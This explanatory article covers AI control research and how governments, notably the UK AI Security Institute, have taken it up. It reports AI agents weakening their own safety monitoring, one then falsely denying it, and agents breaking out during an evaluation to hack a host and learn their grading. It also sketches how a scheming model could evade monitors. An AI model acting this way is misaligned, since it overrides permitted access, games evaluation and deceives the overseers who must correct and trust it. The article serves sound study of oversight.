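# Uptake of AI control ideas by governments, standards bodies and academia

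## What is AI control, and where did the idea come from?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started the field with a paper in December 2023, and at first wrote for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most safety work tries to give a model good aims. Control researchers instead start from the working assumption, called the control premise, that a developer's own model may be acting against the developer, and ask how much damage the model could still do.

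### A coding agent on the company's own systems

Suppose a software company has an AI agent write code on its internal systems. The agent, a program built on a language model, can read files, run commands and submit changes for hours with little supervision. Its work is good, but the company cannot be sure that it pursues only what the company wants.

Watching the agent for longer does not show whether it is loyal, because a disloyal model that wanted people to trust it would also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Researchers call a model "scheming" if it hides its aims to gain power later. According to *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an early 2024 essay from Redwood Research, the only way to confidently rule out scheming without a scientific breakthrough is to show that a model is too weak to scheme.

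Control researchers measure whether the agent could get past the safeguards, and leave open whether it would try to. Redwood Research's *AI Control* page defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned. The approach is modeled on ordinary corporate security. A careful bank arranges things so that a few dishonest employees cannot empty the vault, rather than trying to prove that every employee is honest.

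The company can apply three general kinds of safeguard to the coding agent. It can limit access, so that the agent can reach the files a task needs but not, say the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can monitor actions, usually with a second AI model that reads what the agent does and flags anything suspicious. And it can have people, or models it has better reason to trust, review the work before it takes effect. None of these does much alone. Careful human review is slow, so it covers only a small share of what the agent produces, while an agent that intends harm needs only a handful of bad changes and can choose when to make them. Monitoring takes less effort, so the company can use it to decide which work to review carefully. Limits on access reduce the damage from anything that both monitoring and review miss.

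AI control is distinctive in how it tests such a setup. Testers, called a red team, play the hostile model and look for ways to cause an outcome that the company has declared unacceptable. They then train the actual model to carry out the best attacks they have found. From the results, the company estimates how likely disaster would be if the model really were scheming. Catching the model at sabotage counts as a success, because it gives the company a strong reason to shut the model down. The red team can also take its time, study the safeguards and try again after a failure, which a real schemer mostly cannot do, so its job should be easier. Even so, Redwood discounts the results heavily. If a test puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood's guess in the essay is that the true figure is 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed something.

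IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that had checked tens of millions of work sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the top severity level, which is reserved for behavior such as coherent scheming. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI also admitted that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses, and a hostile model is just what it might miss. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thinks this may have been "benign" over-persistence but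 has no satisfying explanation yet. A safeguard designed on the control premise should hold whether or not the behavior was benign.

### Redwood's argument for cheap adoption

When machine learning researchers first heard that a powerful AI might seize power, they often answered that its makers could simply keep it under guard. People who worried about AI takeover had mostly dismissed that answer because it ignored how a scheming model would try to evade detection, cooperate with other copies of itself and sabotage the safeguards. Redwood accepted this criticism and tested safeguards on the assumption that the model would try to subvert them. The 2023 paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger, did this on a small scale, in a simple programming setting where weaker, trusted models helped to oversee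 a stronger, untrusted one. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, accepted the paper as an oral presentation in 2024.

The 2024 essay turned the method into a strategy. Redwood Research expects that, as companies build stronger models, they will reach AI that is both dangerous and extremely useful before they reach AI that no affordable safeguard can control. The essay calls AI "extremely useful" if it can substantially reduce the risk from later AI systems, mainly by speeding up safety research. If Redwood is right, control would give people a period in which they could use models they do not trust for that work. Companies would not have to wait for a solution to alignment, because the safeguards need no new science. For the models of early 2024, the safeguards would have taken few of a company's resources. Redwood's rough guess was that they would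 take about 10% by the time AI was doubling the speed of the company's work.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) takes the argument for undemanding control measures to its limit by imagining a careless company, in a hurry, with ten employees who take the danger seriously. They might get 3% of the computing budget, and management would reverse any measure that got in a colleague's way. Shlegeris concludes that control research should produce safeguards that such a team could run mostly by itself. Some readers were doubtful. One commenter thought that approximately zero useful measures would leave everybody's workflow alone, and that 0.3% of the computing budget was more realistic. The commenter's one likely exception was checking the company's internal agents after the fact. OpenAI's 2026 system does this, reviewing a session within 30 minutes of its end. At least one undemanding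 measure has therefore been put into practice, but even a sceptic thought that one feasible, so it is little evidence that more demanding measures would work.

A company in a race will be tempted to skip a safeguard that takes up 10% of its resources. Public bodies can check whether the safeguard exists, require it, or fund research into making it less resource-intensive. The 2024 essay named regulation and international agreement as plausible later steps, and suggested that outside evaluators could run the tests. Control suits outside testing better than alignment does, because an outsider can attack a set of safeguards and see whether they hold, while nobody has an agreed way to inspect a model's motives.

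Shlegeris has since moved further in this direction, with reservations. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris is "less into this theory of change" (a few insiders with techniques that require little sacrifice) and more in favour of pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices. But outside pressure distorts what companies do. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, favour ones an inspector can verify, and face lobbying over the wording. A company that answers to a regulator will do what satisfies the regulator, which may or may not reduce the risk.

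Support for outside pressure has also come from people with a very different view of AI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined that summer's incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. They judge that known control methods, which OpenAI had not put in place, would have prevented it. They concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions unprompted. They now want legal liability for what agents do and standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and they would put the next unit of investment into control ahead of alignment.

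### Five terms that share its words

Because "control" is a common word, an official document can use it repeatedly without discussing AI control in the sense described here. The table applies five related terms to the coding agent or its surroundings.

| Term | Meaning | In a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making an AI system's aims match what its developers and users intend | "Better alignment training left the agent with no inclination to hide its mistakes." |
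| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system | "The agent copied itself to an outside server, and the company declared a loss of control." |
| Human oversight | People watching a system, with the power to step in | "Under the human oversight rule, an engineer approves each change the agent proposes." |
| Controllability (engineering) | The possibility of steering a system from any state to any other through its inputs | "The engineers proved the controllability of the cooling system in the agent's data centre." |
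| Controls (computer security) | Protective measures such as passwords, permissions and logs | "The auditor listed the controls on the server where the agent runs." |

AI control is most closely related to alignment. The Alignment Project, a government-backed international research fund, defines control as preventing dangerous actions that an AI system may attempt, and alignment as designing systems that do not attempt them. The fund pays for both under the name "alignment", so a grant's label does not show which it supports. Redwood objects to using "aligned" to mean only "safe", arguing that people stop watching a system they believe to be aligned.

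Loss of control is an outcome, and control research is one way of trying to prevent it. The term "loss of control" covers a wide range of events. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies it to developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. Kapoor and Narayanan apply it to the incidents of 2026, in which the agents were, by their account, still far from causing serious harm. A law can address loss of control without requiring developers to assume that their own models are hostile.

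Human oversight does not assume this either. An engineer who approves the agent's changes will catch honest mistakes but may well approve a flaw that someone deliberately hid. Redwood calls it a misconception that control is only robust oversight, because thorough review covers too few actions and a company can sometimes manage without better review by not using its strongest model for work that is hard to check.

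In engineering, controllability is a mathematical property of a system, and the system has no stake in the outcome. The two vocabularies occasionally appear together. *Out of Control: Why Alignment Needs Formal Control Theory* (2025) lists Redwood's 2023 paper first in its bibliography.

Security controls are harder to separate from AI control, because AI control borrows so many of them. Permissions and logs that keep out a thief or a careless employee become AI control when somebody has designed and tested them against the company's own model. Locking an agent in does not necessarily amount to AI control either. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) discusses the lockdowns that followed the summer's incidents and argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

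### The ceiling, and the worry about false comfort

Control stops working once models become capable enough, as its proponents were the first to point out. The safeguards depend on people and weaker models being able to judge the work of a stronger one. If the gap grows too wide, the safeguards fail, and so do the tests, because the red team can no longer anticipate the model's strategies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, treats such superhuman strategies as the central difficulty in restricting what an AI can do. AISI likewise reports that control methods do not reliably scale past a certain level of capability. Redwood thinks that if companies develop AI as fast as they can, the period between very useful AI and uncontrollable AI could be as short as six months or a year. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful than the field's founders, and think that control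 can keep pace with capabilities given enough investment and the right policy.

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the ceiling is reason enough to work on something else. His *The case against AI control research* (2025) argues that early scheming models are a small part of the danger. The larger part is that a company asks an early AI how to make a much stronger one safe, gets an answer that looks right but is wrong, and acts on it. Control does nothing about an answer that is unintentionally wrong. Shlegeris replied that control "isn't a complete game plan" and is not meant to be one, but that stopping early models from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worth a substantial share of the effort, perhaps 20%. Eight months later Wentworth observed that they had identified their disagreement, which was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had never argued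 it out.

The charge of false comfort goes further, since it would make control harmful. Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, compares control to a dam that holds back small floods, which encourages people to build houses by the river, but fails in a large one. Without control, a weak AI might escape, do visible damage and frighten the public into action, whereas a company using control would stop it and put out a bland statement that its safety systems worked. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper, gives a general form of the worry that covers many kinds of safety measures. If an AI system is bound to fail some day, if a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and if safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail, then those measures do harm on balance. The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, so someone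 who thinks failure is avoidable need not accept it.

A defender of control replied to Kulveit in the comments that looking for misbehaviour should produce more evidence of danger than not looking. The defender also argued that a scheming model's most effective moves, such as quietly sabotaging research or running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, would never be visible outside the company as a warning. The defender did not expect public accidents until it was too late for them to help.

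Events in 2026 have favoured Kulveit on that last prediction. Agents broke out in public while they were still weak enough to be caught, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction as fierce. They also say known control methods would have prevented the best-known case, which is close to what Kulveit feared. However, OpenAI published its October cases, in which agents had tampered with monitoring inside the company, in some detail rather than as a bland statement, though it did so by choice. Kulveit asked whether the company's safety team or the public gets the evidence, and the answer depends a good deal on whether anyone outside the company has the power to ask for it.

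## How can real uptake be told apart from borrowed words?

Counting mentions of "AI control" is a poor way to measure the spread of the idea, because a government can adopt the vocabulary without gaining any power to ask a company for evidence, or gain that power without using the vocabulary. A better measure is how far a document commits somebody to act differently. The table gives a test for each of five levels of uptake. Its sample sentences are fictional and concern a company's coding agent.

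| Level of uptake | Test to apply to a document | Sample sentence that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using the word | Does it use "AI control", or a close equivalent, for safeguards against the AI system itself? | "Our strategy supports research on AI control." |
| 2. Recognising the problem | Does it describe an AI system, and not only a criminal or a careless user, as a possible source of serious harm? | "A coding agent could disable the tools its operators use to stop it." |
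| 3. Accepting the control premise | Does it ask whether safeguards would hold if the developer's own model were trying to defeat them? | "Assess each safeguard as if the agent wanted to get past it." |
| 4. Changing practice | Does it show people, money or a procedure that did not exist before, and some sign that they have done anything? | "In March our testers played the agent and got past the monitor twice." |
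| 5. Imposing a duty | Does it name who must do what, by when, and the penalty for failing? | "A developer that has not run this test by 1 June must pay a fine." |

Replacing "AI control" with "responsible AI" exposes most documents that stop at the first level. If no other sentence would have to change, the writer has borrowed a phrase. The third test is stricter than it looks, because many documents raise concerns about dangerous AI and then propose safeguards that would work only on a cooperative one.

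A document can reach a higher level without reaching all the lower ones. A law might fine companies for failing to report an escaped agent, which meets levels 2 and 5, without requiring them to assess how their safeguards would fare against a hostile model. A university group might assume a hostile model in every experiment but have no authority over anyone. A single score would hide these differences, so it is better to record which of the five levels each document reaches.

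Levels 4 and 5 are also easy to fake. A new team is only an announcement until it produces a result or delays a release. If a law requires each company to follow a safety policy it writes itself, the duty is only as demanding as that policy.

### What it means for officials to use research

Scholars have tried since the 1970s to define how governments use research. Early work looked for *instrumental* use, in which a study leads officials to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Others, including Pelz in 1978, added two looser kinds, which *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) summarises. In *conceptual* use, research gives officials new ideas or a new understanding of a problem but does not change their decisions. In *symbolic* use, officials cite research to justify views they already hold.

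Suppose a ministry is buying a coding agent and receives a set of red-team results. If it responds by cutting off the agent's access to the payroll system, the use is instrumental. If it starts to see the agent as a possible saboteur but buys it on the same terms, the use is conceptual. If it has already signed the contract and quotes the results in a press release to show how careful it was, the use is symbolic. An idea that is merely fashionable should attract mostly symbolic use, where the citation comes after the decision and deleting it would not change the decision.

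Carol Weiss, the best-known scholar of research use, argued in a 1977 article that officials turn to research less for solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than the instrumental use that educators tend to look for. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven ways of thinking about research use, partly so that social scientists would be less disappointed by how little their work seemed to achieve. If Weiss is right, a document that stops at level 2 may show research having its normal effect. But some scholars object that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories, and the objection has force here because the claim that control research "changed how officials think" is almost impossible to refute unless the new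 thinking shows up later in a decision.

Landry and colleagues measured uptake on a ladder rather than sorting it into categories. In early 1998 they sent a questionnaire to 3,252 social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and got 1,229 usable replies. The ladder had six rungs: the scholar had sent results to practitioners, who had read them, cited them, made an effort to adopt them, let them influence a decision and applied them. About a third of the scholars (412) reached the top, while 29% had not sent their results to anyone. These figures are generous because the scholars judged their own influence and passed a rung if that step happened "sometimes".

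Personal contacts, committee work and sending out reports made it more likely that practitioners received the research and read it, but had no detectable effect on later stages of uptake. The users' existing receptiveness mattered at nearly every stage. So if a former control researcher now works in a ministry, that helps to explain how the ministry heard of the idea, but it is much weaker evidence that the ministry has acted on it.

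### Empty forms and passing fashions

Organisations can also adopt a structure without changing how they work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that many organisations set up departments and procedures mainly because funders, courts and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. The new structure often gets in the way of daily work, so organisations "decouple" the two: they keep the structure on paper but don't follow it in practice.

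Outsiders can look for several signs of decoupling. Goals become vague, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Figures on results become hard to find. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and inspectors often go along with it because accrediting agencies and government departments also find it easier to take credentials at face value. A company could similarly appoint a head of AI control and publish a policy, but never let the red team near the agent it uses. A regulator that asked only whether the company had a policy would record full compliance, so it would learn much more by asking how many attacks had got past the monitor.

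Meyer and Rowan argued from examples and left it to others to test their claims. They also did not say that decoupling is bad for society. They noted that staff who feel bound by a ceremonial structure often put real effort into making things work behind it, so an office created for show may later do substantive work.

Fashion is a different way for uptake to fail. Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) defines a fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief, spread by consultants, gurus, business schools and the business press, that a management technique is at the forefront of progress. Its main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting where workers discuss how to improve what they make. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and by one estimate 90% of the Fortune 500 had them. The number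 of articles about them peaked around 1983 and returned to its earlier level by 1986. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

A technique can lose popularity without having been a fashion. Abrahamson points out that a regulator may have withdrawn a requirement, or the problem the technique addressed may have gone away. Popularity can also return after a fall, and interest in employee share ownership rose and fell three times between 1914 and 1986. The tone of the discussion is another clue. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) found in *Management Fashion* that writing about a technique was emotional and uncritical while its popularity was rising, and became reasoned and qualified as its popularity fell. By that measure, control research does not look like a fashion, because its founders discount their own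 test results and say openly at what point the method stops working. A more important test is whether the officials who adopt the idea repeat those reservations.

The two theories make opposite predictions about an idea that is only in vogue. If control is a fashion, the teams and programmes will disappear within a few years, but if it is a decoupled form, they will survive and do very little. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations with the approved structures to last longer than the rest, whether or not the structures work, so survival alone does not prove that the uptake is real.

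It is also too early to tell whether adoption of AI control will last. The founding paper dates from December 2023, so no adoption is much more than three years old. Quality circles were still spreading in 1982, and anyone judging them then would have missed their later decline.

### Privacy by design, from slogan to fine

Privacy by design is the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the start. Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed it in the 1990s and later condensed it into seven principles with headings such as "Proactive not Reactive". An engineer could learn little from them about what to build. In October 2010 an international conference of privacy commissioners in Jerusalem endorsed the idea in a non-binding resolution.

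A sceptic could reasonably have called privacy by design a slogan before the EU made a version of it law. The European Commission proposed this in January 2012, and the EU adopted the law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in April 2016. Article 25 requires any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data to take suitable technical and organisational measures, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. By default, the organisation may process only the data needed for each purpose. The rule took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million for breaching Article 25, after outsiders had harvested the details of about 533 million Facebook users.

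On the table's scale, the 2010 resolution reached levels 1 and 2, and the 2016 regulation reached level 5. The duty was flexible, since Article 25 lets an organisation take the cost of a measure into account, but the fines showed that regulators meant to enforce it. The whole process took over twenty years. Vague early documents are therefore weak evidence that an idea will fail. They are not evidence that it will succeed either, because people remember privacy by design for becoming law and have forgotten most of the slogans that did not.

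The wording changed in the regulation. Article 25 is headed "Data protection by design and by default", so a search for "privacy by design" would miss the most important provision based on that idea.

It is less clear how much credit the slogan deserves. The preamble to the EU's 1995 data protection directive already said that protecting people's data required suitable measures "at the time of the design of the processing system", so European lawmakers had part of the idea before the commissioners campaigned for it. The campaign may have led the EU to turn that remark into a duty with a penalty, or the EU might have done so anyway.

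### Nanotechnology, and work that changed its name

People doubted whether the term "privacy by design" would lead to anything. Nanotechnology, the study and engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, attracted money almost at once, but there was doubt about whether scientists had changed anything except the words they used.

In early 2000 President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. The federal government put about $20.9 billion into it between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Writing in Slate (2016), an insider quotes a colleague who called the word "nanotechnology" "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and recalls chemists, physicists and materials scientists becoming nanotechnologists almost overnight, "at least in public". Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book had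 made the term famous, complained in *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were relabelling work they had done for decades.

Drexler had a personal stake in his complaint. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes how mainstream scientists dismissed his programme of building things molecule by molecule as science fiction once the money arrived. But the paper's history supports part of the complaint. Research centres were adding "nanotechnology" to their names before 2000, and the initiative reinforced the trend. Some earlier work was also relabelled. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986, and histories of nanotechnology now list the prize among the field's highlights, though neither the press release nor the acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology.

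Two quantitative studies bear on this question, but neither fully answers it. In *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2014) tracked the vocabulary of nanotechnology papers over 21 years. In the early 1990s fewer than 10% of the papers used a term beginning with "nano", and by 2010 nearly 80% did. Relabelling could produce this rise, but so could a young field settling on a shared language. Arora and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the two, though they see signs of real scientific development behind the vocabulary.

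Jung and Lee (2013), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, looked at patents instead of words. Using American nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007, they compared how universities and other research institutions changed after the nanotechnology initiative. The universities drew more on knowledge from industry, narrowed the scope of their research and became less likely to produce breakthroughs. If scientists had only changed labels, their inventions should have stayed much the same. The evidence is not conclusive, because an influx of relabelled projects into the sample could produce some of the same pattern. A direct test would compare the same laboratories' projects before and after they adopted the nanotechnology label.

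The money also produced journals and research centres that Rip and Voß expect to outlast the excitement. They report that 18 journals were devoted to nanotechnology in 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still appearing. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on Soft Machines, considers what scientists would do if "nano" went out of fashion. It first suggests that they would cynically relabel their work again, but then drops that answer because the label had not arrived on its own.

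Many scientists probably did adopt the word "nanotechnology" for the money, but that money also paid for lasting institutions. A programme's budget mattered much more than its name. Britain had a "National Initiative on Nanotechnology" from 1986, mostly to raise awareness, and by Rip and Voß's account very little came of it before the end of the 1990s.

People who control a label can also decide that it has spread too far. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, studied five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials at first welcomed newcomers because a bigger field attracted more money. Once entrepreneurs, service firms and scientists were claiming to belong, the futurists and officials tried to narrow the definition. If the founders of control research start complaining that others misuse the term, that will be a sign that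 it has become valuable.

### Weighing a signal

A sign of uptake is informative only if it turns up more often in cases that last than in cases that fade.

A minister's speech praising an AI safety idea is weak evidence that its adoption will last if ministers give such speeches almost as often when adoption doesn't last. In a hypothetical group of 400 public bodies that have adopted an idea, the adoption will last in 100, or 25%. If ministers praise the idea in speeches in 90% of the lasting cases and 80% of the others, there will be speeches in 90 lasting cases and 240 others. Adoption will therefore last in 90 of the 330 cases with a speech, or about 27%.

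Suppose instead that the body commits several years of funding to a team, and that this happens in 60% of lasting cases and 15% of passing ones. That leaves 60 lasting cases and 45 passing ones, so the chance that the case is a lasting one rises to about 57%. In general, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two percentages. For the speech the ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. For the team it is 60/15, or 4, which turns odds of 1 to 3 into 4 to 3.

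Officials copy one another, so ten speeches drawn from the same briefing note are little better evidence than one. Counting each separately would multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times and wrongly raise the chance of lasting uptake to about 52%, nearly as much as the funded team does. The absence of a speech is more informative than its presence. Ten of the lasting cases and 60 of the passing ones lack a speech, so its absence lowers the chance to about 14%.

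The result depends most on how often a signal appears in cases that fade, which is hard to find out. If governments fund teams for passing ideas fairly freely, so that a funded team appears in 45% of those cases instead of 15%, its presence raises the chance of lasting uptake only to about 31%. Most of the large companies that adopted quality circles gave them up within a few years, which suggests that adoption by a large company is weaker evidence than it seems.

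### Cause and survival

"Lasting influence" joins two questions that need different evidence. Did control research cause the adoption? And will the adoption survive?

Judging whether AI control research caused an institution to adopt a practice naturally starts with looking for a traceable link, which could be a citation, shared staff, a contract or shared software. A citation is the weakest evidence of these, because officials can add one after they have decided. Shared software is stronger, since somebody had to choose it and make it work. The practice itself is also evidence, because any competent security team might restrict an agent's permissions without having heard of Redwood Research, but it would be less likely to have testers play the part of the company's own model acting as an enemy.

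Drafting dates have become especially important since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. An incident like that would push governments to restrain AI agents whatever researchers had written, so a rule drafted before it is better evidence of the influence of research than a similar rule drafted afterwards. Research may still have influenced the later rule by giving alarmed officials something specific to ask for.

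One way to judge whether an adoption will last is to ask what would end it. A phrase in a speech disappears when the next speechwriter prefers another. A team ends when someone declines to renew its budget, which can happen with little public notice when money is short. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, although a regulator may not enforce it. The origin of the idea doesn't affect any of this, so a rule that owes nothing to control research may well outlast one that the field's founders helped to write.

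Nanotechnology shows that a field can adopt a word while rejecting the idea behind it. Research under Drexler's word attracted billions of dollars and filled many journals, but the new field excluded his programme. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who became a leading critic of the programme, acknowledged that it had inspired him. The equivalent for AI control would be permanent government teams with "control" in their name that test only for accidents, and never for what a model would do if it were trying to get past them.

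## What has the UK's AI Security Institute built?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, has a team with "control" in its name that tests what a model could get away with if it tried. Its members attack the monitoring systems that AI companies run on their own agents, and tell the companies what got through. The team is small and fairly new, and grew out of an earlier control team that did more theory. No British law requires companies to give it access.

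### The first control team

AISI came to control through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to become AISI's research director and officially started in April 2024. According to his *Reflections on AISI* (2026), the institute's safety case team started shortly after that. *Updates on AISI's work* shows that in August 2024 AISI was planning to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. Sketching such safety cases leads to control fairly quickly, because a developer cannot easily show that its model is loyal.

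The job board Jobijoba still hosts *Control Team*, an AISI advertisement for someone to lead a control team. It is undated, but it is probably older than AISI's 2026 advertisements because its base salaries are lower. The lead would manage three or four research scientists, some with experience of "the control agenda" or of working at a leading AI company. A second group would build imitations of AI companies' internal systems to experiment on. AISI preferred a lead who had worked on control but did not require it, which was sensible because the field had so few people.

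On 11 March 2025, AISI publicly set out plans for its control and alignment teams to work against loss of control, while another team worked against misuse by people. It defined control protocols as safety measures that are "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems", and pointed out that safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand such subversion. AISI had plainly stated the control premise and was hiring people to act on it, so by spring 2025 it had passed the third level of uptake and started on the fourth.

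*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 6 May 2025, has a chapter on control. AISI judged that the leading developers had only "minimal" control measures, which were arguably enough for the models of the time but would not keep up with far more capable ones. The control team would focus on developers' internal use of models, because an agent that works on a developer's own code and servers has unusual opportunities to do harm. A separate team on autonomous systems would study which abilities a model needs to defeat the safeguards, so the control team was not the only one working on the problem. A summary by the technology trade association techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), lists "AI alignment and control" as one of the institute's three priorities.

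### What the team published

The control safety case is the output closest to something a regulator could use. It sketches the argument a developer would have to make before using an agent internally, in this case that the agent could not leak sensitive information. The argument rests on three claims: that the testers drew out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developer cautiously estimated the risk from the results. A reviewer could challenge any of them. But the agent in the sketch is hypothetical, and AISI cannot require a real developer to write such a case.

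An April 2025 paper for people who design tests discussed how control measures could reduce the risk from misaligned models as models become more capable. In July, AISI explained why it was also studying "white box" control, which uses information from inside the model as well as watching what it does.

AISI built ControlArena, an open-source software library, for other researchers. It had released a preview by May 2025 and introduced the full library on 22 October. ControlArena provides ready-made settings that resemble company systems, so two groups can run the same experiment and compare their results. Another paper, in December, tested monitoring systems meant to catch sabotage by coding agents. It is most obviously relevant to developers who run such systems.

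Control was a modest part of AISI's public output even then. Its blog lists 33 posts for 2025, four of them under "Control".

### The move into the Red Team

AISI has continued its control work, but no post since December 2025 carries the "Control" label. In July 2026 it announced a new sub-team in *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* and filed the post under "Red Team".

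An AI Security Institute advertisement from June 2025 places the earlier team in the Solutions Group, alongside teams for safeguards and alignment. By 2026, control was one of three sub-teams in the Red Team, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest*. Its *Control Red Team* advertisement, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, gives the size of the whole Red Team, and its *Sub Team Lead* gives the pay for the control sub-team's leader.

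| | Control team, 2025 | Control Red Team, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in AISI | Solutions Group, with safeguards and alignment | Red Team, with misuse and alignment |
| Size | Three or four research scientists planned at first, plus an experiments team | Part of a Red Team of about a dozen people |
| Main work | Safety cases, theory, new safeguards, shared software and tests | Finding failures in safeguards, chiefly monitoring |
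| Systems under test | Imitations of company systems | Monitors that companies have built, plus experiments |
| Pay offered to the lead | £105,000 to £145,000 | £105,000 to £145,000 |

Nothing here suggests that the work expanded. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), an online digest of an interview with Irving, puts AISI at roughly 200 staff, about half of them technical experts. If that second-hand figure is right, the Red Team is about 6% of the institute, and the people who work on control are only part of that team. The unchanged pay suggests that AISI did not downgrade the job of leading them.

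The team's work narrowed. In 2025 it planned to invent new safeguards, write more safety cases and study how well human reviewers catch sabotage. The September 2026 advertisement describes a "current bet" on monitoring, because developers rely on it most and there is no settled way to evaluate it. Other teams at the AI Security Institute may have taken on some of the remaining work. The institute now has a Model Transparency team, which studies whether evaluations and monitoring can still be trusted when models detect that they are being watched.

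The move was more than a relabelling because it changed what AISI tests. Irving recalls that no developer had control measures in place when AISI began its control research, so the researchers had to simulate a defence before they could attack it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since put monitors on their agents. A government team can now attack a safeguard that a company depends on, and the result matters to people outside the research field. Giving up some theory for this seems reasonable, at least while the monitors keep failing.

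The new team is open about the limits of its work. In the September advertisement, AISI describes whether control measures would catch a capable model intent on harm as "largely untested". In the July announcement, it adds that finding weaknesses in a monitor is different from estimating how often a real agent would get past it, and that it has not yet worked out how to get from one to the other. AISI can therefore tell a developer that its monitor has weaknesses, but it cannot yet provide the certification a regulator would want, that a monitor is good enough.

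### How much of this comes from Redwood Research?

Much of AISI's control work is connected to Redwood Research. AISI's statement of March 2025 twice uses the phrase "intentional subversion", which is in the subtitle of Redwood's founding paper on AI control. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood co-wrote both the control safety case and the April 2025 paper. The 2026 advertisement for a sub-team lead lists Redwood first among the outside groups the lead would work with, ahead of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

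The staff links are harder to trace. AISI promised its first lead colleagues who already knew the control agenda, but didn't say where they had worked. Because the agenda was new, most people with that experience had probably got it from Redwood or its collaborators. Irving, however, came from DeepMind, and the Red Team, which now includes this work, became known for breaking safeguards against human misuse. AISI staff also work with the wider field. Jacob Merizian, who leads an AISI workstream, mentors at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and lists control first among the topics on offer.

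These links make it very likely that control research led AISI to adopt the idea. AISI was also recruiting for control more than a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the team cannot have been a reaction to that incident. But because the people who invented control helped AISI adopt it, AISI's support is weaker evidence for the idea than support from a body that had examined it independently and reached the same view.

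AISI has become more independent of Redwood as its work has moved towards real systems. According to the July announcement, control researchers have mostly studied stylised contests between attackers and defenders, and testing a particular company's monitor raises questions the field had not faced. Answering them will depend more on access to companies than on Redwood's theory.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading developers for that access, since it cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and they think this arrangement has been under threat. This gives AISI a reason to be tactful, but it has said publicly that it found weaknesses in every version of Anthropic's monitor that it tested. It is less clear what AISI would do if it found something that ought to delay a release.

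### Who has used the work?

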